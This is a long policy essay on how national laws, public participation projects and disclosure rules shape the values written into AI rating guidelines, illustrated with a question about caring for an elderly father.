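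Several clauses bear on the father's question. The model should avoid taking sides too soon, admit when values conflict, respect "individual and collective agency" and consider effects across generations. Together these clauses favor the balanced answer, C. Under another clause, the model should prefer "steady, careful steps" to abrupt shifts. That clause is in the article on collective decisions and seems to describe Swiss politics, but a judge could apply it to a family and mark down any answer that supports a sudden move abroad.

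### What OpenAI will and won't adapt

Most countries can't build a leading model, so many governments want a local version of somebody else's. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a trial version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. The company said it was exploring similar projects with other countries.

OpenAI allows a local version of ChatGPT to change its language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. It also promises that when a response is changed because of local laws, ChatGPT will tell the user in that response what kind of information is missing and why, and identify anything added. These promises apply to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. A ministry that builds its own service on OpenAI's models must still follow the company's bans on severe harms such as persecution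 and mass surveillance, but the promise about the balance of facts doesn't cover that service in the same way.

OpenAI has also promised not to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, the hidden instructions that set up a conversation. This would rule out using them to make the Estonian version favor one party's account of history.

Tone is easy to separate from substance when a model gives a date or a statistic, but much harder when it gives advice. Versions for two countries could give the same facts about the father's care and the same salary figures, yet one could describe the move as "a brave step" and the other as "a painful separation". Users could reasonably take these as different recommendations.

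### What China requires

Governments can require developers to have clear rules and apply them properly, whatever the rules say. They can also require developers to include particular values, and China does both.

The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 8 requires providers to write clear, specific and workable annotation rules, train their raters, assess annotation quality and check samples of the work. A company with almost any values could comply with that article. Article 4, on content, requires services to uphold the "core socialist values", bans material that incites people to overthrow the state or split the country, and requires providers to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex and age.

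For the details of annotation, providers can turn to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025). This national standard, in force since November 2025, is formally a recommendation. Companies including Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It covers much of what a careful company would do anyway:

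- Rules for usefulness and rules for safety are separate, and both include examples.
- Raters take an exam on the law, the rules and how to recognize risks. Those who fail can't start work.
- One person rates and another reviews. If raters disagree, an arbitrator decides and keeps a record.
- Safety items should make up at least 3 percent of the data.
- If more than 5 percent of the safety items fail review, the company discards the batch.

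The exam can screen out raters who read the rules differently, and the arbitrator settles any remaining disputes. In Coyne's terms, the raters are an extension of the company and, through it, of the state.

In one of the standard's sample pairs, a user planning a trip asks for an introduction to Beijing. The preferred answer praises the city as an important symbol of the Chinese nation, and the rejected one advises going to Nanjing instead. According to the note, the rejected answer fails because it isn't useful. A rater could also conclude that a good answer about the capital should praise it.

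The values themselves are in a companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which says safety rules should cover 31 listed risks. The list begins with violations of the core socialist values, including harm to the "national image", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of other people's rights. Unlike the MLCommons test, it treats occupation as a ground of discrimination. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns in its translation of the draft annotation standard, also titled *Cybersecurity Technology*, that "safety" here includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

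The companion standard also requires developers to have at least 500 test questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, customs and history, so a model can't pass by refusing every delicate question. Raters therefore have to learn what an acceptable answer looks like as well as which topics are dangerous. It is less clear how strictly regulators apply these rules. In the introduction to its translation of the State Administration's text, CSET doubts that the tougher measures are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

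Neither the 31 risks nor the twelve official core values mention duty to parents, but China's constitution obliges adult children to support their parents. A Chinese guideline could therefore treat support for the father as a legal duty and still leave open whether the user should take the job, because a child can support a parent by sending money from abroad.

### What the United States requires of its suppliers

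American federal rules on models' values apply to what the government buys. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Crowell, reports that the order bars agencies from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas" and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

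The budget office director's memo of December 11, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets out two principles and how agencies are to carry out the order. Truth-seeking means giving accurate answers based on evidence and admitting uncertainty. According to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, ideological neutrality means that developers may not intentionally build in political or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

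The memo is drier in tone than the order. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that the memo uses the word "woke" only when giving the order's title, and compares the text to the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts. CDO Magazine reports that vendors can use training summaries and evaluation scores to show compliance, and that agencies shouldn't ask for the model's weights. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages applying the guidance to them as well.

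The policy was still in force in late 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, says it took effect on March 11, 2026 and expects it to lapse on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office acts. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers to include both principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

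A neutrality requirement still leaves somebody to decide what counts as an ideology. The order's main example comes from an American political argument, much like xAI's instructions about "woke ideology". One official might see a guideline against assuming that daughters will be the caregivers as ordinary fairness, while another might see it as a social agenda.

Because the rule includes the word "intentionally", it barely applies to a company that carelessly trains a model to put careers before parents. A company that deliberately corrects this tendency might have to defend the correction, unless users can readily see the judgment behind it. The rule therefore gives suppliers a reason to publish their guidelines, although many cultural assumptions never become visible enough to publish.

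### Clear rules and prescribed values elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly imposes the first kind of duty. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, Article 10 requires good annotation and labeling practices and data that takes account of the geographical and behavioral setting where people will use the system. It doesn't specify which customs should take precedence. Ordinary family advice isn't listed as a high-risk use, so this article wouldn't apply to the father's question.

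In March 2024, by contrast, India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to ensure that their AI models don't permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections, but it gave no instructions about guidelines or raters. A developer could cite the advisory when refusing the landlord's letter, but would still need its own definition of discrimination.

| Text | Who has to follow it | Duty to have clear rules | Duty about what the rules say |
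|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Public services in mainland China | Workable rules, trained raters, checks | Core socialist values, no discrimination |
| China's two standards | The same services, as a recommendation | Exams, separate reviewers, rejected batches | Cover 31 listed risks |
| US order and memo | Sellers of language models to federal agencies | Documents that show compliance | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
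| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Sound annotation, data suited to the setting | No list of values |
| India's 2024 advisory | Online platforms | None | No bias, no threat to elections |

A requirement that companies disclose their rules is easier to defend across cultures than one that dictates what the rules say, because disclosure leaves the choice of rules to the company. Dictating the rules can also protect people, as a ban on caste discrimination does, but it gives the current government influence over every conversation with the model, including conversations about that government.

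### Where national versions go wrong

National versions, like most cultural tests, treat a country as one culture. More than a quarter of Estonia's people speak Russian as their first language, and a version built around the national curriculum may suit Russian-speaking students less well than their classmates. ArabPref records that hand-holding is acceptable for married couples in Tunisian cities, without implying that the same is true in the countryside. Most rules of this kind aren't limited to part of a country.

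Using only a few raters can hide disagreement within a country. ArabPref assigned two or three to each country. If 60 percent of people in a country accept a norm, two raters chosen at random will both accept it 36 percent of the time. In those cases, the data will contain a national norm with no sign that 40 percent of people reject it.

Official norms can also displace popular ones. A constitution, a travel advisory and a censor's list all describe what an authority expects, which may differ from what people privately think. A law against drinking shows what the police may punish, but not what families say about an uncle who drinks. For this reason the Swiss survey was a sensible check, even if its questions were too easy to agree with. A government that writes the list of norms itself has less interest in finding out that its citizens disagree.

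People and models also cross borders. China's Interim Measures cover services to the public in mainland China, so they don't protect or restrict a Chinese student using a chatbot in Toronto. But an open model trained to meet Chinese standards can spread the values in those standards to anyone who downloads it. The influence can also be indirect. For Apertus, an Alibaba model judged answers against a Swiss charter, and the team didn't test whether using that model affected the results on sensitive subjects.

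One base model may then have to meet several governments' requirements. A developer could sell the same model to a US agency, which wants neutrality on political questions, and offer it to the public in China, where the law requires support for one set of political values. No single default meets both demands, so the developer has to add the differences afterwards, through extra training, hidden instructions or filters, and retest every version whenever the base model changes. Just covering ArabPref's 200 topics in all 22 countries would take 4,400 separate norms.

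Training on national norms may not help local users either. ArabPref's example about gifts names Egypt. A model trained on such examples could learn to apply Egyptian manners to questions that mention Egypt but keep its usual default for users who don't name their country, as in Branco and colleagues' test.

### The father's question in a Swiss and a Jordanian version

Suppose a company offers two versions of its chatbot, one for Switzerland and one for Jordan. For the Swiss version, an AI judge applies the Swiss AI Charter. For the Jordanian version, the company copies ArabPref's method and asks two raters in Amman about an invented pair of behaviors. The preferred behavior is to arrange work so that someone in the family can look after the father at home, and the discouraged one is to move away and leave him with paid carers. Both raters accept the pair, so it becomes training data.

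| Situation | Swiss version | Jordanian version |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives no priorities | C, which sets out both claims | B, which puts duty first |
| The user has decided to go | Helps to plan the move | Probably still argues for staying |
| The father would be in danger alone | Raises the danger first | Raises the danger first |
| The user lives in Zurich and the father in Amman | C, perhaps with Swiss care services that can't help him | B, though the user may not share the norm |

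The second row shows the worst fault in the Jordanian version. The raters judged a behavior without knowing anything about the user, so the data contains no exception for a user who has already talked to their family and decided. Under the Swiss charter, the model should avoid paternalism, which gives this user some protection. In the last row, neither version works well if the company chooses the version by the user's location.

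A better Jordanian version would change less. Raters in Amman would supply facts about local care, the relevant Jordanian law, and a respectful way to discuss a parent's decline. Both versions would apply the conditional rule to the choice between career and father, so a user in Amman who has decided to leave would get help with the move.

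## Letting outsiders write, read and check the rules

In the Jordanian example, the company decided that raters in Amman would supply facts and manners, while the user would choose between career and father. People in Amman might have wanted a say in the company's decision. Some developers have begun to ask the public what their models should do, but they rarely let outsiders read the detailed rating rules or check how raters applied them.

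### Who took part

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, asked American adults to propose and vote on principles for a model. Anthropic then trained a model on the result, as Huang, Liao and colleagues describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that the company used to revise its Model Spec. At Google DeepMind, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, drew up rules from focus groups with women and with Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants.

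Two other projects collected preference data instead of rules. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose and scored the replies without a guideline. Meta's Community Alignment dataset comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

| Project | People | Where from | What they did |
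|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | United States | Proposed principles and voted on them |
| OpenAI's survey | About 1,000 | 19 countries, a third of them in the US | Ranked four answers to each prompt and gave reasons |
| STELA | 44 | United States | Discussed sample conversations in eight focus groups |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Held 8,011 conversations and scored the replies |
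| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them not in English |

Each project left people out. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They matched their sample to the US population by age, gender, income and region, but their survey company couldn't match it by race. OpenAI and PRISM required participants to read English, and PRISM's participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

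### How opinions became rules

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training on principles couldn't fulfill, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

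The software then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 95 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 79 percent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475, and misses the cutoff of 0.723. The formula therefore gives the smaller group more protection than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) implies when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

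The same formula tends to exclude statements on which cultures disagree. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other agree that the model should put users' own plans before their parents' wishes. That statement scores 0.24. The opposite statement, with 35 and 85 percent agreement, scores 0.30. Both fail, while "AI should be respectful" passes easily. The resulting constitution gives the model no direct guidance on the father's question.

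Huang and colleagues found little polarization in the votes and took this as a sign of common ground among the public. Some of the agreement probably comes from how general the statements were. The researchers acknowledge that people may accept a principle and still disagree about how to apply it. They let the model resolve conflicts between principles.

OpenAI instead had participants rank answers to between 5 and 20 prompts without reading the Model Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

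That 80 percent is only weak support for the Spec. OpenAI points out that it had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. The model may have agreed with participants because it had learned what people like, regardless of what the Spec said. Running the model again without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

To turn disagreements into proposals, OpenAI had a reasoning model suggest changes to the Spec and test whether they improved agreement. A researcher also read the responses and wrote proposals by hand. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. However, a researcher could not read all the responses if a million people took part.

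In STELA, two researchers converted what participants said into rules. When someone complained that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", this became a rule against being rude or judgmental toward the user. Outside experts then checked that the wording was faithful to the discussions. The process produced 38 rules, which the researchers sorted by topic and compared with published rules for three chatbots:

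| Rules | Avoiding harm | Impartiality | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's early constitution | 30.5% | 0% | 4.9% |
| Sparrow | 37.5% | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama 2 | 73.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| STELA | 10.6% | 21.3% | 19.1% |

The STELA rules emphasized impartiality and helpfulness, even though the researchers had chosen sample conversations in which a chatbot might offend the participants' own group. The samples also limited what came up, since people reacting to examples may not mention a right that no example threatens. None of the STELA rules concerned human rights such as privacy, though the rules for Claude and Llama 2 did.

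One rule, which combines comments from three of the four communities, is that the chatbot should not assume a user's identity, preferences or intentions. It closely resembles the conditional rule's instruction not to guess the user's priorities from their name, language or country.

### The answers people could choose from

Asking more people doesn't help if they see only one kind of answer. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. People in every country differed widely on the two scales of the values map that Tao and colleagues used. Nearly all the models' English answers fell in the map's secular and self-expressive corner, which covered only 41 percent of people's preferences.

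Developers usually run a model several times on the same prompt to produce answers for raters. On average across the models, only 15 percent of sets of four answers included one with traditional values.

The same thing could happen with the father's question. If the model writes answer B 4 percent of the time, about 15 percent of sets of four will contain it. Even if 40 percent of raters prefer B, it can win in only about 6 percent of all sets. Almost everyone would appear to want A, even though the guideline and the raters were both fair.

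Zhang and colleagues instead told one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single reply. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent. When they tried to train models toward each end of the two scales, models fine-tuned on ordinary sets of answers did little better than chance against the originals, but those fine-tuned on the varied sets won about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so these figures are better evidence that models can learn from varied answers than of what human users would prefer. OpenAI took a similar precaution in its survey by writing three answers reflecting different opinions for each prompt.

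The choice of participants matters too. Kirk and colleagues found that one of Meta's models ranked seven places lower among PRISM participants from Asia than it did overall, while a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. They also simulated letting 100 people choose a model for everybody. In the US data, 100 white participants seemed to make a better choice for the population as a whole than a representative 100 did, but a worse one for people who weren't white, a loss that the population average would have hidden. When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others, they preferred it only 45 percent of the time, so any single default would have disappointed many of them.

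### What changed in the models

Collective Constitutional AI offers the clearest comparison, because Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's list and the other using the company's. The two lists overlapped by about half. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behavior than bad.

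On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the company's version in all nine categories, including disability. The two models did equally well in mathematics and language. Raters found them about equally helpful but judged the company's version slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 percent of comparisons.

When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles explained why it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model also declined more often to give political opinions, which made its survey answers 2 to 3 points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. So people can write rules that make a model's answers less like their own opinions, and they may want that, even though it would count as a failure in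 a survey comparison.

The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI's survey led to changes in the Model Spec, including its guidelines on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). The version that followed, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), permits a persuasive speech for a political candidate if it addresses a broad audience. It still bans erotica in most contexts and political messages designed to manipulate particular groups. OpenAI didn't report how much the survey changed its models' behavior, and STELA produced a set of rules rather than a trained model.

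### Who kept the last word

In Coyne's terms, all five projects treated the public as evidence. Participants had no authority because none of the developers had agreed beforehand to follow their decisions. OpenAI staff weighed the survey's proposals against safety policy, planned products and practical limits. The company was less likely to accept changes to the Spec's firmest rules, and it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

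One reason for this caution was that someone ranking four answers can't tell whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. But the company also decided which reasons were good enough, and participants couldn't appeal.

Huang and colleagues also made consequential choices, though they tried to keep them neutral. They included 95 ideas in the public's constitution to make it comparable to Anthropic's own, which contained 95. The length of the company's document therefore determined how many of the public's ideas were included. The researchers published their data so that others could try a different cutoff.

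Kirk and colleagues call participation in projects like their own, PRISM, "thin", because the people who give feedback usually don't share in the profits. PRISM paid £9 an hour. Meta's contractors earned more for Community Alignment, between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education, but they had no say over how the company used the data.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more participation is the right goal. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Himmelreich argues that AI doesn't generally need this kind of democratic approval to be legitimate, and that broad participation duplicates existing institutions. Himmelreich adds that participation takes resources, which can create new injustices, and that the public can overlook moral problems. Himmelreich would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

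The point about legitimacy is persuasive for a chatbot that users can easily replace, as Steingrüber and Baum also argue, but less so for one that people depend on. The objection about duplication holds only if public institutions already supervise rating rules, but few do. Himmelreich's worry about the demands of participation applies best to schemes that expect ordinary people to attend meetings unpaid.

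Participation can also be useful without conferring legitimacy. In one STELA sample, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry disqualified them from a scholarship. A participant objected that this could discourage someone from pursuing a degree based on very little information. A developer might have checked only whether the reply was polite. If a company wants this kind of help, it should call the process a consultation. If it wants to claim a public mandate, it should commit in advance to adopt proposals that pass an agreed threshold or publish its reasons for rejecting them.

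Regular rounds would also let the public react to the results. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI reported pilot studies with about 1,000 people. Six months later, it published the survey, which was about the same size. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment, but it did not announce a new round. Researchers continue to reuse older opinions. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, draws on PRISM data from late 2023 to study how to adapt models to individual users.

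### Publishing the rating rules

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can debate written principles more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. This is true of a behavior document, but raters often work from much more detailed guidelines. OpenAI doesn't try to include every internal policy distinction in its published Model Spec, which may leave out details, though it promises that the text is consistent with how it wants its models to behave. A reader can learn from the spec that the model should be objective on contested questions, but would need the rating guideline to learn whether a rater should mark down an answer for quoting a commandment about parents.

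In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (Willison, 2025), the programmer Simon Willison made a similar point about Meta's leaked standards, which told staff and contractors what chatbot behavior to accept. He found it understandable but frustrating that such documents are kept secret, because they are among the best descriptions of how a chatbot is likely to behave.

Companies have reasons to keep their rating guidelines secret. Users who know exactly which requests a model should refuse can word a dangerous one so that the rule doesn't cover it. Guidelines also take time and money to write, and a competitor could copy them. Outsourcing firms usually promise clients confidentiality, so a contractor who shares a guideline can lose the job or be sued.

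The first reason justifies withholding rules about weapons or hacking, but it hardly applies to rules about advice on parents. Google publishes the manual for its search raters even though website owners can make money by exploiting it. A company can also publish a rule while keeping its gold labels secret, much as a school publishes a syllabus but not the exam.

Trade secrecy is a better reason to delay publication than to avoid it. Once a company has replaced a guideline, a rival gains less from the old version, while researchers can still use it to explain an older model. OpenAI has placed its Model Spec in the public domain so that others can use it. Confidentiality mostly protects the client, who can waive it. The company should still remove users' conversations and raters' names before publishing.

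A company that isn't ready to publish all its rules could start with those on family, religion, politics, offense and tone. Readers in other countries are most likely to notice cultural assumptions in these rules, and the rules rarely contain information that could help someone build a weapon.

### What followed the Meta leak

The reaction to Meta's rules shows that disclosure can have large but uneven effects. Meta had removed the passages on romantic conversations with children before Reuters published its report on August 14, 2025. The next day, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and asked Meta for every draft and version of the document, a list of the products it covered and the names of those responsible. Later that month, 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would hold them accountable for harm to children.

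Meta then said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children. The commission can issue such orders without suspecting a particular company of breaking the law. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

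These responses concentrated on children, understandably given what the document allowed. Its exception for statements that demean people by race and its rule on false stories about public figures received much less official attention. A leak therefore tends to correct the rules that shock nearly everyone, and is unlikely to lead to a Senate inquiry into a guideline that ranks careers above parents.

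A leak also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the corrected guidelines. The public learned what Meta's contractors were using afterward because Business Insider obtained a newer set of guidelines that September. If Meta had published both versions, outsiders could have compared them line by line.

### What companies must document

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation that describes, where relevant, how they obtained, selected and labeled their data. Regulators can inspect this documentation, but the public has no general right to read it.

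The Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots, to document their training methods, their key design choices and what they designed the model to optimize for. These requirements don't mention rating guidelines, but a company that uses RLHF can hardly explain what it optimizes for without describing them. Providers of the most powerful models must also describe any alignment and fine-tuning. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request these documents but must protect trade secrets in them. The public gets only a summary of the training content, so a user in Lyon who wonders why a chatbot keeps recommending the job abroad can't look up the rule, though a regulator probably could.

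American state laws cover less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Its whistleblower protections cover employees who work on such risks, which excludes most contract raters. New York's RAISE Act also concerns severe harm. A rating guideline on family duty would therefore not be relevant under either law, though one on bioweapons could be.

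Another California law, AB 2013, comes closer. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the types of labels in it. A company could probably comply by stating that people had compared pairs of answers for helpfulness, without revealing how it defined "helpful". xAI sued to block the law, arguing in part that it forces companies to give up trade secrets.

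AI companies also promised the White House in 2026 that they would hire outside auditors. Depending on their scope, those audits may not cover rating rules. An auditor who checks only whether a company has a safety team and follows its own procedures could approve a guideline without asking whose norms it contains.

### What an audit would need

An auditor who reads only the current guideline can't tell how it shaped the model. Older wording may have produced most of the ratings, and the company may have dismissed the raters who interpreted the guideline differently. A useful audit would also need records such as earlier versions of the guideline and rater dismissals.

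| Record | What it could show about the father's question |
|---|---|
| Every version of the guideline, with dates, reasons and approvals | When "respect for the user" became "free from pressure by relatives", and who agreed to it |
| The guideline version behind each rating | Whether ratings made under the old wording still affect the reward |
| Raters' countries and the company's hiring tests | Whether gold labels screened out people who put family duty first |
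| Individual ratings, with reasons where raters gave them | Whether a clear lead for A hides a stable minority for B |
| The AI judge's model, instructions and test results | Whether the judge treats an appeal to duty as pressure |
| Objections from raters and complaints from users | Which rules cause trouble, where, and what the company did about it |

Some of these records already exist elsewhere. China's annotation standard tells companies to record how an arbitrator settled a dispute between raters. Community Alignment includes ratings from at least ten people for each of 2,582 prompts and explanations for 44 percent of its comparisons. A developer could keep similar records for a sample of contested questions without collecting ten ratings for every prompt.

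Suppose the share of ratings that favor A on family questions rises from 60 to 85 percent in a month. The company changed the wording of its rule that month, but it also hired raters through a new supplier. To tell which change caused the rise, the auditor would need the old wording and the hiring records. The auditor could then ask the new raters to judge 200 of the same pairs under the old wording. If they choose A 62 percent of the time, the new wording probably caused most of the rise. If they choose it 83 percent of the time, the change of raters more likely explains it.

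Rater records need protection. If a country has only two raters, naming the country nearly identifies each of them, and a record of their views on religion or family could harm them there. The auditor could see individual records under a duty of confidentiality and publish only figures for larger groups.

Appeals would reveal problems the company hasn't thought to test for. At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, and people from several departments approve the final version. Contract raters see hard cases every day, so they need a similar way to reach someone who can change the rule, without risking their pay.

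Users also need a way to complain, but complaints alone would be misleading. Many users will never object, because someone who receives answer A usually doesn't know that the model could have written B or C. The auditor should also ask the model the father's question in several languages, as a company can with its AI judge, and compare the answers with the published rule.

When an appeal succeeds, the company has to fix both the guideline and the ratings made under the old wording. Those ratings will continue to favor A until the company removes them, gives them less weight or has people rate the pairs again. The company should publish the new wording with the reason for the change, and tell the rater or user who objected what it did. People from several countries should review major revisions before they take effect, because a replacement written in the same California office could repeat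 the original assumption in different words.
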